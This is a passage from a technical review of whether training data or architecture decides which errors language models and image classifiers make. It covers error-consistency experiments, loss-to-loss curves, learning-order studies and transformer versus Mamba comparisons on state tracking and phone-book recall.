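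Merrill and colleagues tested the theory by training a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid on short programs:

- In state tracking, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while the other two stayed nearly perfect. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model scored 22% after 128 updates, and guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%.
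- In state-based recall, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed essentially perfect. Without them it fell to 57% on the hardest setting, where guessing gives 50%.

These results fit the theorems well. But the training made both tasks easier to learn, because the models also trained on programs that showed intermediate values. Ordinary text seldom shows such values so systematically.

### What trained models learn

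Most state-tracking tasks are easier than following five cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts these tasks into four levels and identifies which models can handle each level for inputs of any length. A model that can handle one level can also handle the levels above it in the table.

| Kind of change | Example in a program | Models that can track it in theory |
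|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | Transformers with fixed-precision numbers |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues |
| Update a value using itself | x = x + 5 | Idealized transformers whose precision grows with the input |
| Swap values | (x, y) = (y, x) | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues |

The researchers then trained models on each level and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 changes. Models with recurrent layers succeeded on the first three levels at every length, even without negative eigenvalues, but had only limited success with swaps on long sequences. The transformers did worse than the theory allows, so what an architecture can represent is only an upper limit on what it learns. They failed on longer sequences even when each value was set only once, and they did not learn the swaps even at the lengths they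 had trained on.

Results differed for models pretrained on general text. Open models of every architecture in the study, including hybrids, did well when values were set once, got worse when values were overwritten and failed completely on swaps. Commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two fell steeply as sequences got longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. So a pretrained hybrid and a pretrained transformer can both fail on a task that the hybrid should, in theory, do better. If a skill rarely helps predict ordinary text, both models may fail to learn it, despite the hybrid's greater capacity.

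### What the proofs say about shared errors

Where a proof does apply, no training data can remove the failure. Two transformers trained on different documents would both lose track of the cups on a long enough sequence, because neither can represent the solution. A suitable recurrent layer, or room to write out the intermediate steps, would address the cause. Similarly, two recurrent models with different training data would both run out of memory on a long enough random text, though they might fail on different parts of it.

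It is unclear how often such problems come up in ordinary use. Merrill and colleagues say only that hard state tracking could conceivably come up when a model predicts natural text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* argues that many tasks with real source code need more state tracking than current models can express or have learned, though it also suggests that simpler kinds of tracking may matter more in practice than the five-cup problem. Many errors that people want a second model to catch are of another type, such as a wrong date or a popular misconception about a medicine. Stating the correct date doesn't require copying a long text or following a long series of swaps, so these theorems give no reason to expect a transformer and a recurrent model to get different dates wrong.

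## Image-classifier experiments that change data and architecture separately

The earliest experiments to separate the effects of data and architecture used image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one category from a fixed list. Classifiers take little enough compute to train that researchers can train dozens and change one factor at a time. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million for training and 50,000 for testing. AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks that differ in depth and in how their layers connect. A vision transformer instead applies attention to patches of the picture.

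### The order in which networks learn images

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting weights and counted how many copies classified each image correctly at each stage of training. The copies learned the images in almost the same order. At each stage, for most images, nearly all of the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had learned independently, then when each copy was right on half of the images, about half of the copies would have been right on a typical image.

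Different architectures also shared this order. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early a group of networks learned it. The scores from ResNet-50 and DenseNet had a correlation of 0.97, almost as high as the 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50s. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet was still 0.87, even though AlexNet had an error rate of 45% and ResNet-50 had 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. The order also barely changed when groups of networks trained on different random portions of the training set.

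Hacohen and colleagues tested whether some pictures are easier for any learner. They trained AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The correlation between its learning order and that of neural networks was only 0.35. The networks also stopped sharing an order when they trained on randomly labeled pictures or had to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of points. The shared order therefore seems to need both natural data and something that neural networks have in common, such as the simplicity bias described earlier.

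### Changing one factor at a time

Two networks can learn in the same order and still end up with different errors. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured the final errors. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then other networks that differed from it in optimizer, learning rate, starting weights, image order or architecture. They also compared two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet.

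Error consistency (agreement on which images the networks get right, corrected for accuracy) was around 0.7 whichever factor changed. Replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 made about as little difference as allowing small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic. All the networks had accuracies between 66% and 71%, so differences in accuracy can't have distorted the results much. For two networks that are each 69% accurate, a value of 0.7 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 79% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 31%.

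The two networks trained on different halves had no training images in common, yet their errors overlapped about as much as those of networks trained on the same images. This suggests that disjoint training sets alone don't make errors independent. But both halves came from one collection, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the data differ in kind.

### Easy and impossible images

Meding and colleagues attribute the overlap mostly to the test images. Thirteen of their networks all got the same 48.2% of the images right and the same 14.3% wrong. If the images had been equally difficult and the networks independent, all thirteen would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on almost none. The average network was wrong on 31% of the images, so almost half of its errors were on images that all thirteen got wrong.

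Wrong labels explain only a small part of this. The impossible images often show several objects or present an object in an unusual way. When nine observers were shown one easy and one impossible image, they correctly picked the one that was harder for a network 81% of the time on average.

The researchers then compared eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. For these models, 46.0% of the images were still easy and 11.5% were still impossible, though this count allowed one model to differ from the rest. Some of the eleven had been trained on other data, but this did not make all of the hard images easier.

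When Meding and colleagues removed the easy and impossible images from the test set, error consistency fell sharply, and for many pairs of networks it came close to zero. They concluded that architecture and training choices affect what a network learns, but that these images hide the effect.

The fall is partly a result of how Meding and colleagues chose the images. In a study of only two networks, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with thirteen networks, and they point out that two networks can still agree on an image that a third gets wrong. Still, removing images doesn't create new disagreements. Two networks with an accuracy of 69% and an error consistency of 0.7 disagree on about 13% of the full test set, and the same disagreements make up about a third of the much smaller set left after the removal. A developer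 who wants one network to catch another's mistakes can't remove the impossible images, because mistakes on those images need to be caught too.

Some images may be impossible to classify correctly because they don't contain enough information. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, found a likely example in an aerial image of farmland with 204 wavelength measurements per pixel. They trained ten types of model on the same pixels to recognize land cover. The ten included a transformer, a state-space model and three methods that are not neural networks. The models' scores differed substantially, but all ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in all five runs with different random seeds. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that every model misclassified came from mistaking one particular class for another.

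The two classes apparently look too similar in these measurements to tell apart. If so, another architecture or more training pixels from the same sensor would not help much, and separating the classes would require a different kind of measurement. The test covered only one scene, and Faghih and colleagues gave every model at most a 5×5 patch of pixels to keep training and test data apart. The state-space model's designers intended it for larger patches, so the test may understate how well it can perform.

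For images of medium difficulty, the patterns a network happens to learn may matter more. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied this on CIFAR-10 in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They defined a network's features as the main directions in which its last layer's activity varies, and matched features between networks by how strongly they correlated. Features common in the data appeared in many networks, while rare ones appeared in only a few.

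Jiang and colleagues found that in a group of 20 ResNet-18s, pairs with more features in common generally made more of the same mistakes. Even the pairs with the least overlap shared at least 35% of their mistakes. The researchers then compared 24 convolutional architectures. Pairs with only one to three features in common tended to share far fewer mistakes, though some networks with different features still failed in similar ways. Using different architectures can therefore reduce the overlap in errors, but finding different features in two networks does not establish that their errors differ.

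### Training on different kinds of images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on different kinds of images, including Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints ImageNet photographs in the style of various paintings. Repainting preserves the shapes of objects but replaces their textures, so a network trained on these images has to rely less on texture. The table gives the error consistency between an ordinary ResNet-50 and each of four other networks on five sets of altered images. All but the second of the four were trained on ordinary ImageNet.

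| Test images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | Vision transformer | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Stylized images | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Edges | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

On four of the five sets, changing the data reduced agreement much more than replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16 did. On silhouettes the gap was only 0.04 (0.71 against 0.67). Lack of texture can't fully explain this exception, because edge drawings have no texture either. The silhouette and edge sets contain only 160 images each, which is too few to interpret a difference of 0.04, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.58 on edges. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed this benchmark and found that many of the differences between models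 in how closely their errors matched people's were not statistically significant.

Differences in accuracy may also exaggerate the effect of changing the data. A network trained on stylized images should recognize them much better than one trained without them, and a gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can go. At accuracies of 90% and 40%, for example, the maximum is 0.14. The error consistency of 0.09 on stylized images is therefore weak evidence that the two networks make unrelated errors.

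Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks agree because they rely on the same shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but aren't what people mean by the category. Any flexible enough architecture would learn them. This would explain why a vision transformer agrees fairly well with ResNet-50, and why BagNet-9 usually agrees much less. BagNet-9 classifies a picture from patches only nine pixels wide and ignores their arrangement, so it can't learn some of the patterns that the others can. It trained on the same data as ResNet-50, yet their error consistency on silhouettes was only 0.14. So architecture can have a larger effect than data if it is restrictive enough, though a restricted network will often be less accurate too. Geirhos and colleagues tested only these few pairs, and they said it was an open question why the dataset had such a large effect.

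Newer work suggests a somewhat larger role for architecture. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' errors with people's on distorted images and found that models from the same architectural family tend to resemble people in a way characteristic of that family, although vision transformers did not form reliable subgroups. This is only indirect evidence that the models behave alike, because two models can resemble people to the same degree and still make different errors.

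### Which differences help when models are combined

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 models and compared them with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To make the comparison fair, they limited their main analysis to models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. They counted the images that only one model in a pair classified correctly. On average, this number was lowest when the models had different random initializations. It was higher for different training settings, and rose further for different architectures, then training objectives, then datasets.

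The table lists some of their pairs. The kappa column gives the error consistency that their figures imply.

| Second model | Main differences from the ResNet-50 | Only one model right | Kappa | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, larger dataset | 12.5% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
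| CLIP-S | Architecture, objective, dataset | 16.9% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN | Architecture, objective, dataset | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

The best pair combined the ResNet-50, which had 76.5% accuracy, with ALIGN, which had 75.5%. ALIGN learns from pictures and their captions, and this version never trained on ImageNet's labels. Averaging the two models' predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%, while adding a second ResNet-50 raised it only to 77.3%. Part of the gain came from specialization. CLIP, which also learns from captions, did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture did not specialize this way.

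Even the best pair's errors were far from independent. Its figures imply that ALIGN misclassified about 53% of the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong. An independent model with ALIGN's accuracy would have misclassified about 25% of those images, and the second ResNet-50 misclassified about 83%.

The models that differed most in this study had different training objectives as well as different data, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge, so the study is weaker evidence for the effect of data than it may appear. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures with captions, whereas the ResNet-50 learns to predict labels. The ViT-S/16 also learned to predict labels, but it trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet. The ViT-B/16, which trained only on ImageNet, disagreed with the ResNet-50 on more images than the ViT-S/16 did. Adding more data of a similar kind therefore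 had no obvious effect on the errors.

The more accurate models provide weak evidence that data matters even without a new objective. BiT, which first trained on Google's internal JFT photographs with ordinary labels, was 82.9% accurate. On 15.9% of the images, either BiT or the model it was paired with was right, but not both. For EfficientNet-B3, which trained on ImageNet alone and was 80.9% accurate, that figure was 11.5%. The small difference in accuracy can't easily explain that gap. But BiT and EfficientNet-B3 also differ in architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data either.

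The training objective may matter less than it appears to. SimCLR, which learns without labels from altered versions of each picture, handled some kinds of distortion unusually well. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary supervised networks trained on the same alterations behaved the same way, so the alterations, rather than the objective, explained SimCLR's robustness.

### How far the results apply to language models

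There is some direct evidence that the pattern extends to text. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 attention-based recurrent networks to label Stack Overflow questions by programming language, and found that they also learned the examples in a common order. But all 100 had the same architecture, and choosing one of 20 labels is very different from writing an answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that released language models also agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but these models differ in too many ways for this to isolate a cause.

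The image experiments probably understate how much architecture can affect the behavior of language models. A classifier receives a picture of fixed size and gives one answer. It never has to repeat a long passage or track a hundred changes to a variable, the tasks on which theory predicts the clearest differences between transformers and state-space models. High agreement between a convolutional network and a vision transformer is therefore little reason to expect the same from a transformer and a Mamba model on a long document.

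Training two language models on separate parts of one web crawl would be similar to training networks on the two halves of ImageNet, which produced heavily overlapping errors. Training one model on the Pile and another on Reddit comments would be closer to the comparison with Stylized-ImageNet. However, Stylized-ImageNet changes one known property of every picture, and no similar procedure can remove all the misleading patterns from a text collection.

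The reason the models are wrong also matters. A question with two reasonable meanings resembles an impossible image, and different training text may not help with it. A medical misconception that is common in a web crawl is more like a shortcut. Any flexible architecture could learn it from that text, and a model trained on text that rarely repeats the misconception would be more likely to avoid it.

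## Language-model experiments on loss and the order of learning

Two studies from 2025 are the strongest experimental evidence that data matters more than architecture for language models. One compares models' losses on different kinds of text, and the other tracks how their predictions for individual words change during training. Both include transformers and state-space models trained on the same text.

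### Loss-to-loss curves

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another. They saved copies of models at different stages of training, called checkpoints, and plotted each one as a point. The horizontal axis showed the loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the vertical axis showed the loss on other data, such as a set of science questions. As a model improves, its points move down and to the left along a loss-to-loss curve. For a test question, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

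The curves follow a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses a model could reach on them with unlimited size and unlimited training text of the same kind. The researchers fit the constants K and κ to the points. Suppose E_x = 2.5, E_y = 3, K = 2 and κ = 0.5. A checkpoint with a loss of 3.5 on the first dataset should then have a loss of 5 on the second. When the first loss has fallen to 2.75, the second should be 4.

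If a transformer and a Mamba model lie on the same curve, equal loss on FineWeb-Edu implies about equal loss on the science questions, even if one model needed far more computation to reach that loss. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing the lowest loss each architecture reaches, because small models are very sensitive to their training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random settings for transformers of several sizes. Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A poor choice of settings could easily make either architecture look worse than it is, but in a loss-to-loss plot, a badly tuned model should still lie on the same curve, only higher up.

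Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected over 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama transformers and Mamba models, with up to about 420 million weights, on FineWeb-Edu, C4 (a cleaned web crawl) or a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. They added public models, including GPT-style transformers with up to 20 billion weights. They expressed losses in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. Then they changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

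| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Averaged over the interval, changing the training data shifted the curve by 0.11 bits per byte, while changing the architecture shifted it by 0.01. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

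Some of the data effect is unsurprising, since a model trained on C4 will be better at C4 than its loss on FineWeb-Edu suggests. But the training data also shifted the curves for multiple-choice tests, where a match between training and test data is a less obvious explanation.

### Where the architectures differed

The averages don't show some of the variation. The table gives losses for the largest models Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained, measured after about 8 billion tokens. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag consists of questions about which continuation of a short passage is most sensible.

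| Training data | Model | FineWeb-Edu | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
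| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

Training data affects HellaSwag loss much more than architecture does. Models trained on the Pile and on C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but their HellaSwag losses differ by about 0.3. Switching between Mamba and Llama changes the HellaSwag loss by at most 0.03.

The claim that architecture barely matters describes the average over tests better than it describes individual tests such as ARC-Easy. The two larger models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on that dataset but differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, more than the 0.27 gap between the Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4. A slightly smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu differs by 0.36 in the same direction. When the larger models are trained on either of the other two datasets, the gap is only about 0.1, in the opposite direction. Some of these differences may be noise.

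The study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues also covers a limited range of models. The public Mamba models reach only 2.8 billion weights and were all trained on the Pile, so the study compares architectures above about 420 million weights on only one dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that GPT, Llama and Mamba cover the dominant designs and that others are unlikely to behave differently, but their study includes no hybrid architectures.

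Follow-up work in 2026 has not settled the question of scale. Lourie and colleagues adopt the result and call it "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way to express loss). They tested it on transformers with 4 million to 268 million weights, some with randomly chosen depths and numbers of attention heads. Models with equal loss had a similar spread of scores on six multiple-choice tests. This supports the result, but the models are smaller than the original ones, none is a state-space model, and all were trained on FineWeb-Edu. These experiments are too limited to establish Lourie and colleagues' claim that loss "fully captures capability" for fixed data.

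Other work suggests that the text also determines how fast models learn. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two properties of the text to predict how quickly loss falls with more data. The first, γ, is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer, and the second, β, is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The theory predicts that the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to (amount of data)^(−γ/2β). For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of about −0.185. Ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the reducible loss. The prediction matched the measured learning curves, and different architectures gave consistent estimates of γ.

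Kim and colleagues provide evidence that the effect of data is causal. They ranked the documents in a web collection called DCLM by how much each one brought the collection's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. They then trained transformers with about 1.3 billion weights on 70 billion tokens from the best-ranked 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or from the whole collection. Each stricter selection raised accuracy on the seven benchmarks, but accuracy on four others showed no clear trend. Random subsets of one collection gave nearly identical scores, as described earlier, so whether a web crawl is split deliberately or at random may determine how much models trained on its parts differ.

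### The order in which models learn to predict words

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked at individual words. They trained a transformer and two modern recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, each with 130 to 169 million weights. They trained all three on the same passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in the same order, and repeated the training with six random seeds. They also included public transformers with up to 12 billion weights, some trained on OpenWebText and others on the Pile. They analyzed over 1,400 checkpoints on more than 110,000 words, each in a sentence that did not appear in either training set.

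They compared the probability that a model gave each word with three simple predictors:

- The word's overall frequency in a text collection.
- Its n-gram probability, which comes from counting short sequences of words. The 5-gram probability of "tea" after "a nice cup of" is the share of occurrences of those four words that continue with "tea".
- The similarity in meaning between the word and the words before it.

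All the models went through the same phases in the same order, though the timing varied. At first their predictions followed word frequency. They then moved away from it as they came to resemble 2-gram probabilities, then 3-gram probabilities and so on. Hacohen and colleagues had found a similarly stable order in image classifiers.

Together, the three predictors explained at most 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when models had learned little beyond how common each word is. The share then fell, though never below 50% even for the largest models. It fell most for the largest transformers, at about the stage when they began to outscore smaller ones on benchmarks. The abilities people care about most are therefore probably in the part of behavior that the three predictors don't explain.

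Michaelov and colleagues also compared the newly trained models directly. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, any two models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when the architectures differed. This correlation is better evidence for Betker's claim than equal average loss, because it compares predictions word by word.

But the test made agreement between models easy. The researchers kept only sentences with no capitalized words after the first, which excluded nearly all names of people and places and so most of the facts a model might get wrong. Each context was part of a single sentence, too short to test a state-space model's memory. The Mamba and RWKV models had also been trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

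### Similar behavior from different data

Models trained on the Pile and on OpenWebText went through the same phases. N-gram counts from one collection predicted the behavior of models trained on the other about as well as counts from the models' own training text. Changing the dataset made little difference, which would be surprising if the dataset determined behavior.

One explanation is that the two collections are nearly the same by this measure, since common English words and phrases are common in both. Michaelov and colleagues suggest another explanation, that next-word prediction may be the largest influence on these phases. They could not test this because every model in their study was trained to predict the next word. A masked diffusion model trained on the same text would be a better test.

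The results are compatible with the finer-grained measurements of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Two models can both learn word frequencies before longer phrases and still end up with different strengths, for example because one was trained on more educational text. Some regularities seem to hold for any large collection of English, while others depend on the particular collection used for training, so "data decides" is too simple a summary.

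How similar the order of learning looks across models also depends on when researchers count a skill as learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which nine models learned a set of skills. When a skill counted as learned once a model scored above 0.5, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.86. When the threshold was half of the model's own best score on the task, the average fell to 0.53, and the correlation for one pair was only 0.09. A fixed threshold probably makes models look more alike because every model passes it first on the easy tasks.

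### Equal loss with different errors

None of this shows that two architectures trained on the same data make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, three models answer four true-or-false questions, always choosing the answer they assign the higher probability. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to the correct answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
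| Question 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Question 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Question 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average loss | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Wrong answers | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |

The loss on each question is the negative logarithm of the number in the table, so each model's average loss is (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92. The models are also equally accurate, and all three could share a single point on a loss-to-loss plot. But A and B never fail on the same question, so their error consistency is −1, while A and C always fail on the same question, so theirs is 1.

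Even models with the same loss on every question can behave differently. Suppose a question has four options, and two models each give the correct one a probability of 0.2. One model gives 0.7 to the second option and the other gives 0.7 to the third. Their losses are identical because loss depends only on the probability given to the correct option. Yet they give different wrong answers, which helps anyone trying to detect errors by comparing models.

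Real models are unlikely to be as opposed as A and B, whose log-probabilities have a correlation of −1. Michaelov and colleagues measured correlations of at least 0.93 between their small models. Models with a correlation of 0.93 can still differ considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that log-probabilities vary across words with a standard deviation of 3 nats in both models. The differences between the models then have a standard deviation of 3 × √(2 × 0.07), or about 1.1 nats. With a difference of that size, one model gives a word about three times the probability that the other does, for example 30% instead of 10%. The correlation is high mostly because the same words are easy for both models to predict.

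We also cannot infer much from equal loss when both models perform poorly. One of the Mamba models in the study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but its loss there still followed the power law. A Llama model with the same loss might be guessing too, and the overlap between their guesses is weak evidence about whether they share misconceptions.

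### A transformer and a recurrent model with equal loss

Larger models show a milder version of the pattern in the toy example. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid, each with 1 billion weights and trained on the same mixture of text. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had roughly equal average loss. They then separated the tokens by type.

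On tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than the transformer's, so the transformer typically gave the correct token 11% to 22% more probability. The recurrent model was better at predicting nouns, verbs and similar words that did not repeat an earlier phrase, and the two models' average losses were about equal. Li and Merrill had selected the word types on which a larger hybrid model gained most, so the recurrent model's advantage on them is partly expected. Its weakness at repetition is consistent with the theory of fixed-size memory.

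This doesn't contradict the loss-to-loss result, but it shows how much that result depends on the choice of tests. Short questions about science and common sense seldom require a model to copy a phrase from much earlier in the text. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues had plotted loss on repeated phrases on the vertical axis, their transformer and Mamba curves might well have separated.

Most of the differences between architectures were small, however. Li and Merrill also compared a transformer and a hybrid, each with 7 billion weights and trained in closely matched ways. On content words, such as nouns and verbs, the hybrid's loss was 0.038 nats lower, which means it gave the correct word about 4% more probability. Its advantage was 0.024 nats on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and it almost disappeared on long repeated phrases. These results fit Betker's claim well if the claim is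 judged by typical predictions.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also argue that averaging the loss over tokens discards information that predicts how models do on particular tasks. They trained a neural network on public checkpoints to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve based on loss. The network also worked for architectures it had not seen, which suggests that the link between training progress and task scores is similar across architectures. It does not predict which questions a model gets wrong.

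Mayilvahanan and colleagues call it an open question whether their result implies similar behavior. One test would be to give the same questions to a transformer and a Mamba model with equal loss, then compare their error consistency with that of two transformers trained from different seeds. The models would have to be large enough to answer most of the questions without guessing, which probably means larger than those in their study.

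## Matched language models that fail on different tasks

It is easier to see where architecture matters in matched models with billions of weights than in the small models above. Transformers and recurrent models trained on the same text score about equally on most short questions, but their scores differ sharply when the answer has to come from earlier in the prompt.

### A gap that closed with more training

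In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model (Mamba's faster successor) at NVIDIA. Each had about 8 billion weights and was trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. The researchers then trained another transformer and another Mamba-2 model on 3.5 trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

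| Test | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five short tests | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| Average of five short tests | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| MMLU | 1.1 trillion | 46.3 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 3.5 trillion | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| MMLU without answer letters | 1.1 trillion | 39.2 | 38.2 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was 17 points behind the Transformer on MMLU and only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of this gap came from the format of the test. Normally, the prompt lists four answers labeled A to D, and researchers check which letter the model assigns the highest probability. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the list and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the two models scored almost the same.

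They conclude that both models had the same knowledge, but that Mamba-2 needed more training to connect an answer with its letter. The equal scores don't quite establish this, because the models may have answered different questions correctly. Still, the format clearly accounted for most of the gap. The gap shrank to 1.4 points after 3.5 trillion tokens, but the extra data may not be the only reason, because the longer runs also used larger batches and a higher learning rate.

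A difference of this kind is a poor basis for independent errors. It could easily disappear in the next, longer training run.

### A gap that remained

Waleffe and colleagues also gave the models a phone book of random names and numbers and asked for one person's number. The transformer was nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of the texts it had trained on. After the shorter training run, Mamba-2 started making mistakes at about 500 tokens. After the longer run, it was still inaccurate beyond about 1,000 tokens. Its wrong answers tended to share several digits with the right number, so it had stored some information about the entry.

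The two models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens closely resemble the first pair in Betker's bet, a transformer and a Mamba model with the same training data and about the same MMLU score. The phone-book result shows that models matched on data and exam score can still differ greatly in what they can do. It doesn't refute Betker's prediction, which was about typical responses.

As in the earlier phone-book calculation, limited memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the numbers in 1,000 tokens would fill only a tiny part of one layer's memory.

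Waleffe and colleagues also tried naming the person before showing the phone book, so the model needed to store only one number. Accuracy improved but still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

### Why Mamba misses the right entry

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, investigated this failure in the same Mamba-2 model. At each token, every Mamba layer computes gates that control how much it writes to its memory. In simplified form, with Δ for the gate and a for a positive constant learned in training, the update is

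new state = e^(−aΔ) × old state + Δ × B × current input

If a = 1, a gate of 3 keeps only 5% of the old state and gives the new token a large weight, while a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% and gives the new token almost no weight. To remember one phone number, the model should therefore use large gates for the number's digits and small gates for everything after them.

A layer computes its gates only from its own representation of the current token, so the gates can't single out a digit in the right entry until earlier layers have added the information that it belongs to the person in question.

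Yarden and colleagues more than doubled the model's accuracy on long phone books by flagging the right entry with the word "target" directly before it, even though the amount to remember was the same. When they ran the model without the flag but replaced the gates for the phone number's ten digits with those from the flagged run, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Putting the unflagged run's gates into the flagged run removed the flag's benefit. Multiplying the gates for those ten digits by a constant could make the model nearly perfect.

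To see when the information arrived, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell the right entry from the others using each layer's activity. With the flag, one or two layers were enough. Without it, the classifiers' accuracy took nearly ten layers to peak, and the gates began to reflect the difference only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already processed it.

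They found similar trends in Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model that Mistral AI trained with an emphasis on code. It was more accurate, so they tested it on longer phone books, but the flag still helped. The two models had different training data and post-training, which suggests that Mamba-2 models trained on different text would probably share this weakness.

The experiments cover only prompts that name the person first. When the question comes last, the model has to store every entry, so limited memory may matter more. More text of the same kind did not close the gap, but it is unclear whether other training data would. Yarden and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may put too little weight on distant context, and Waleffe and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on phone books would help.

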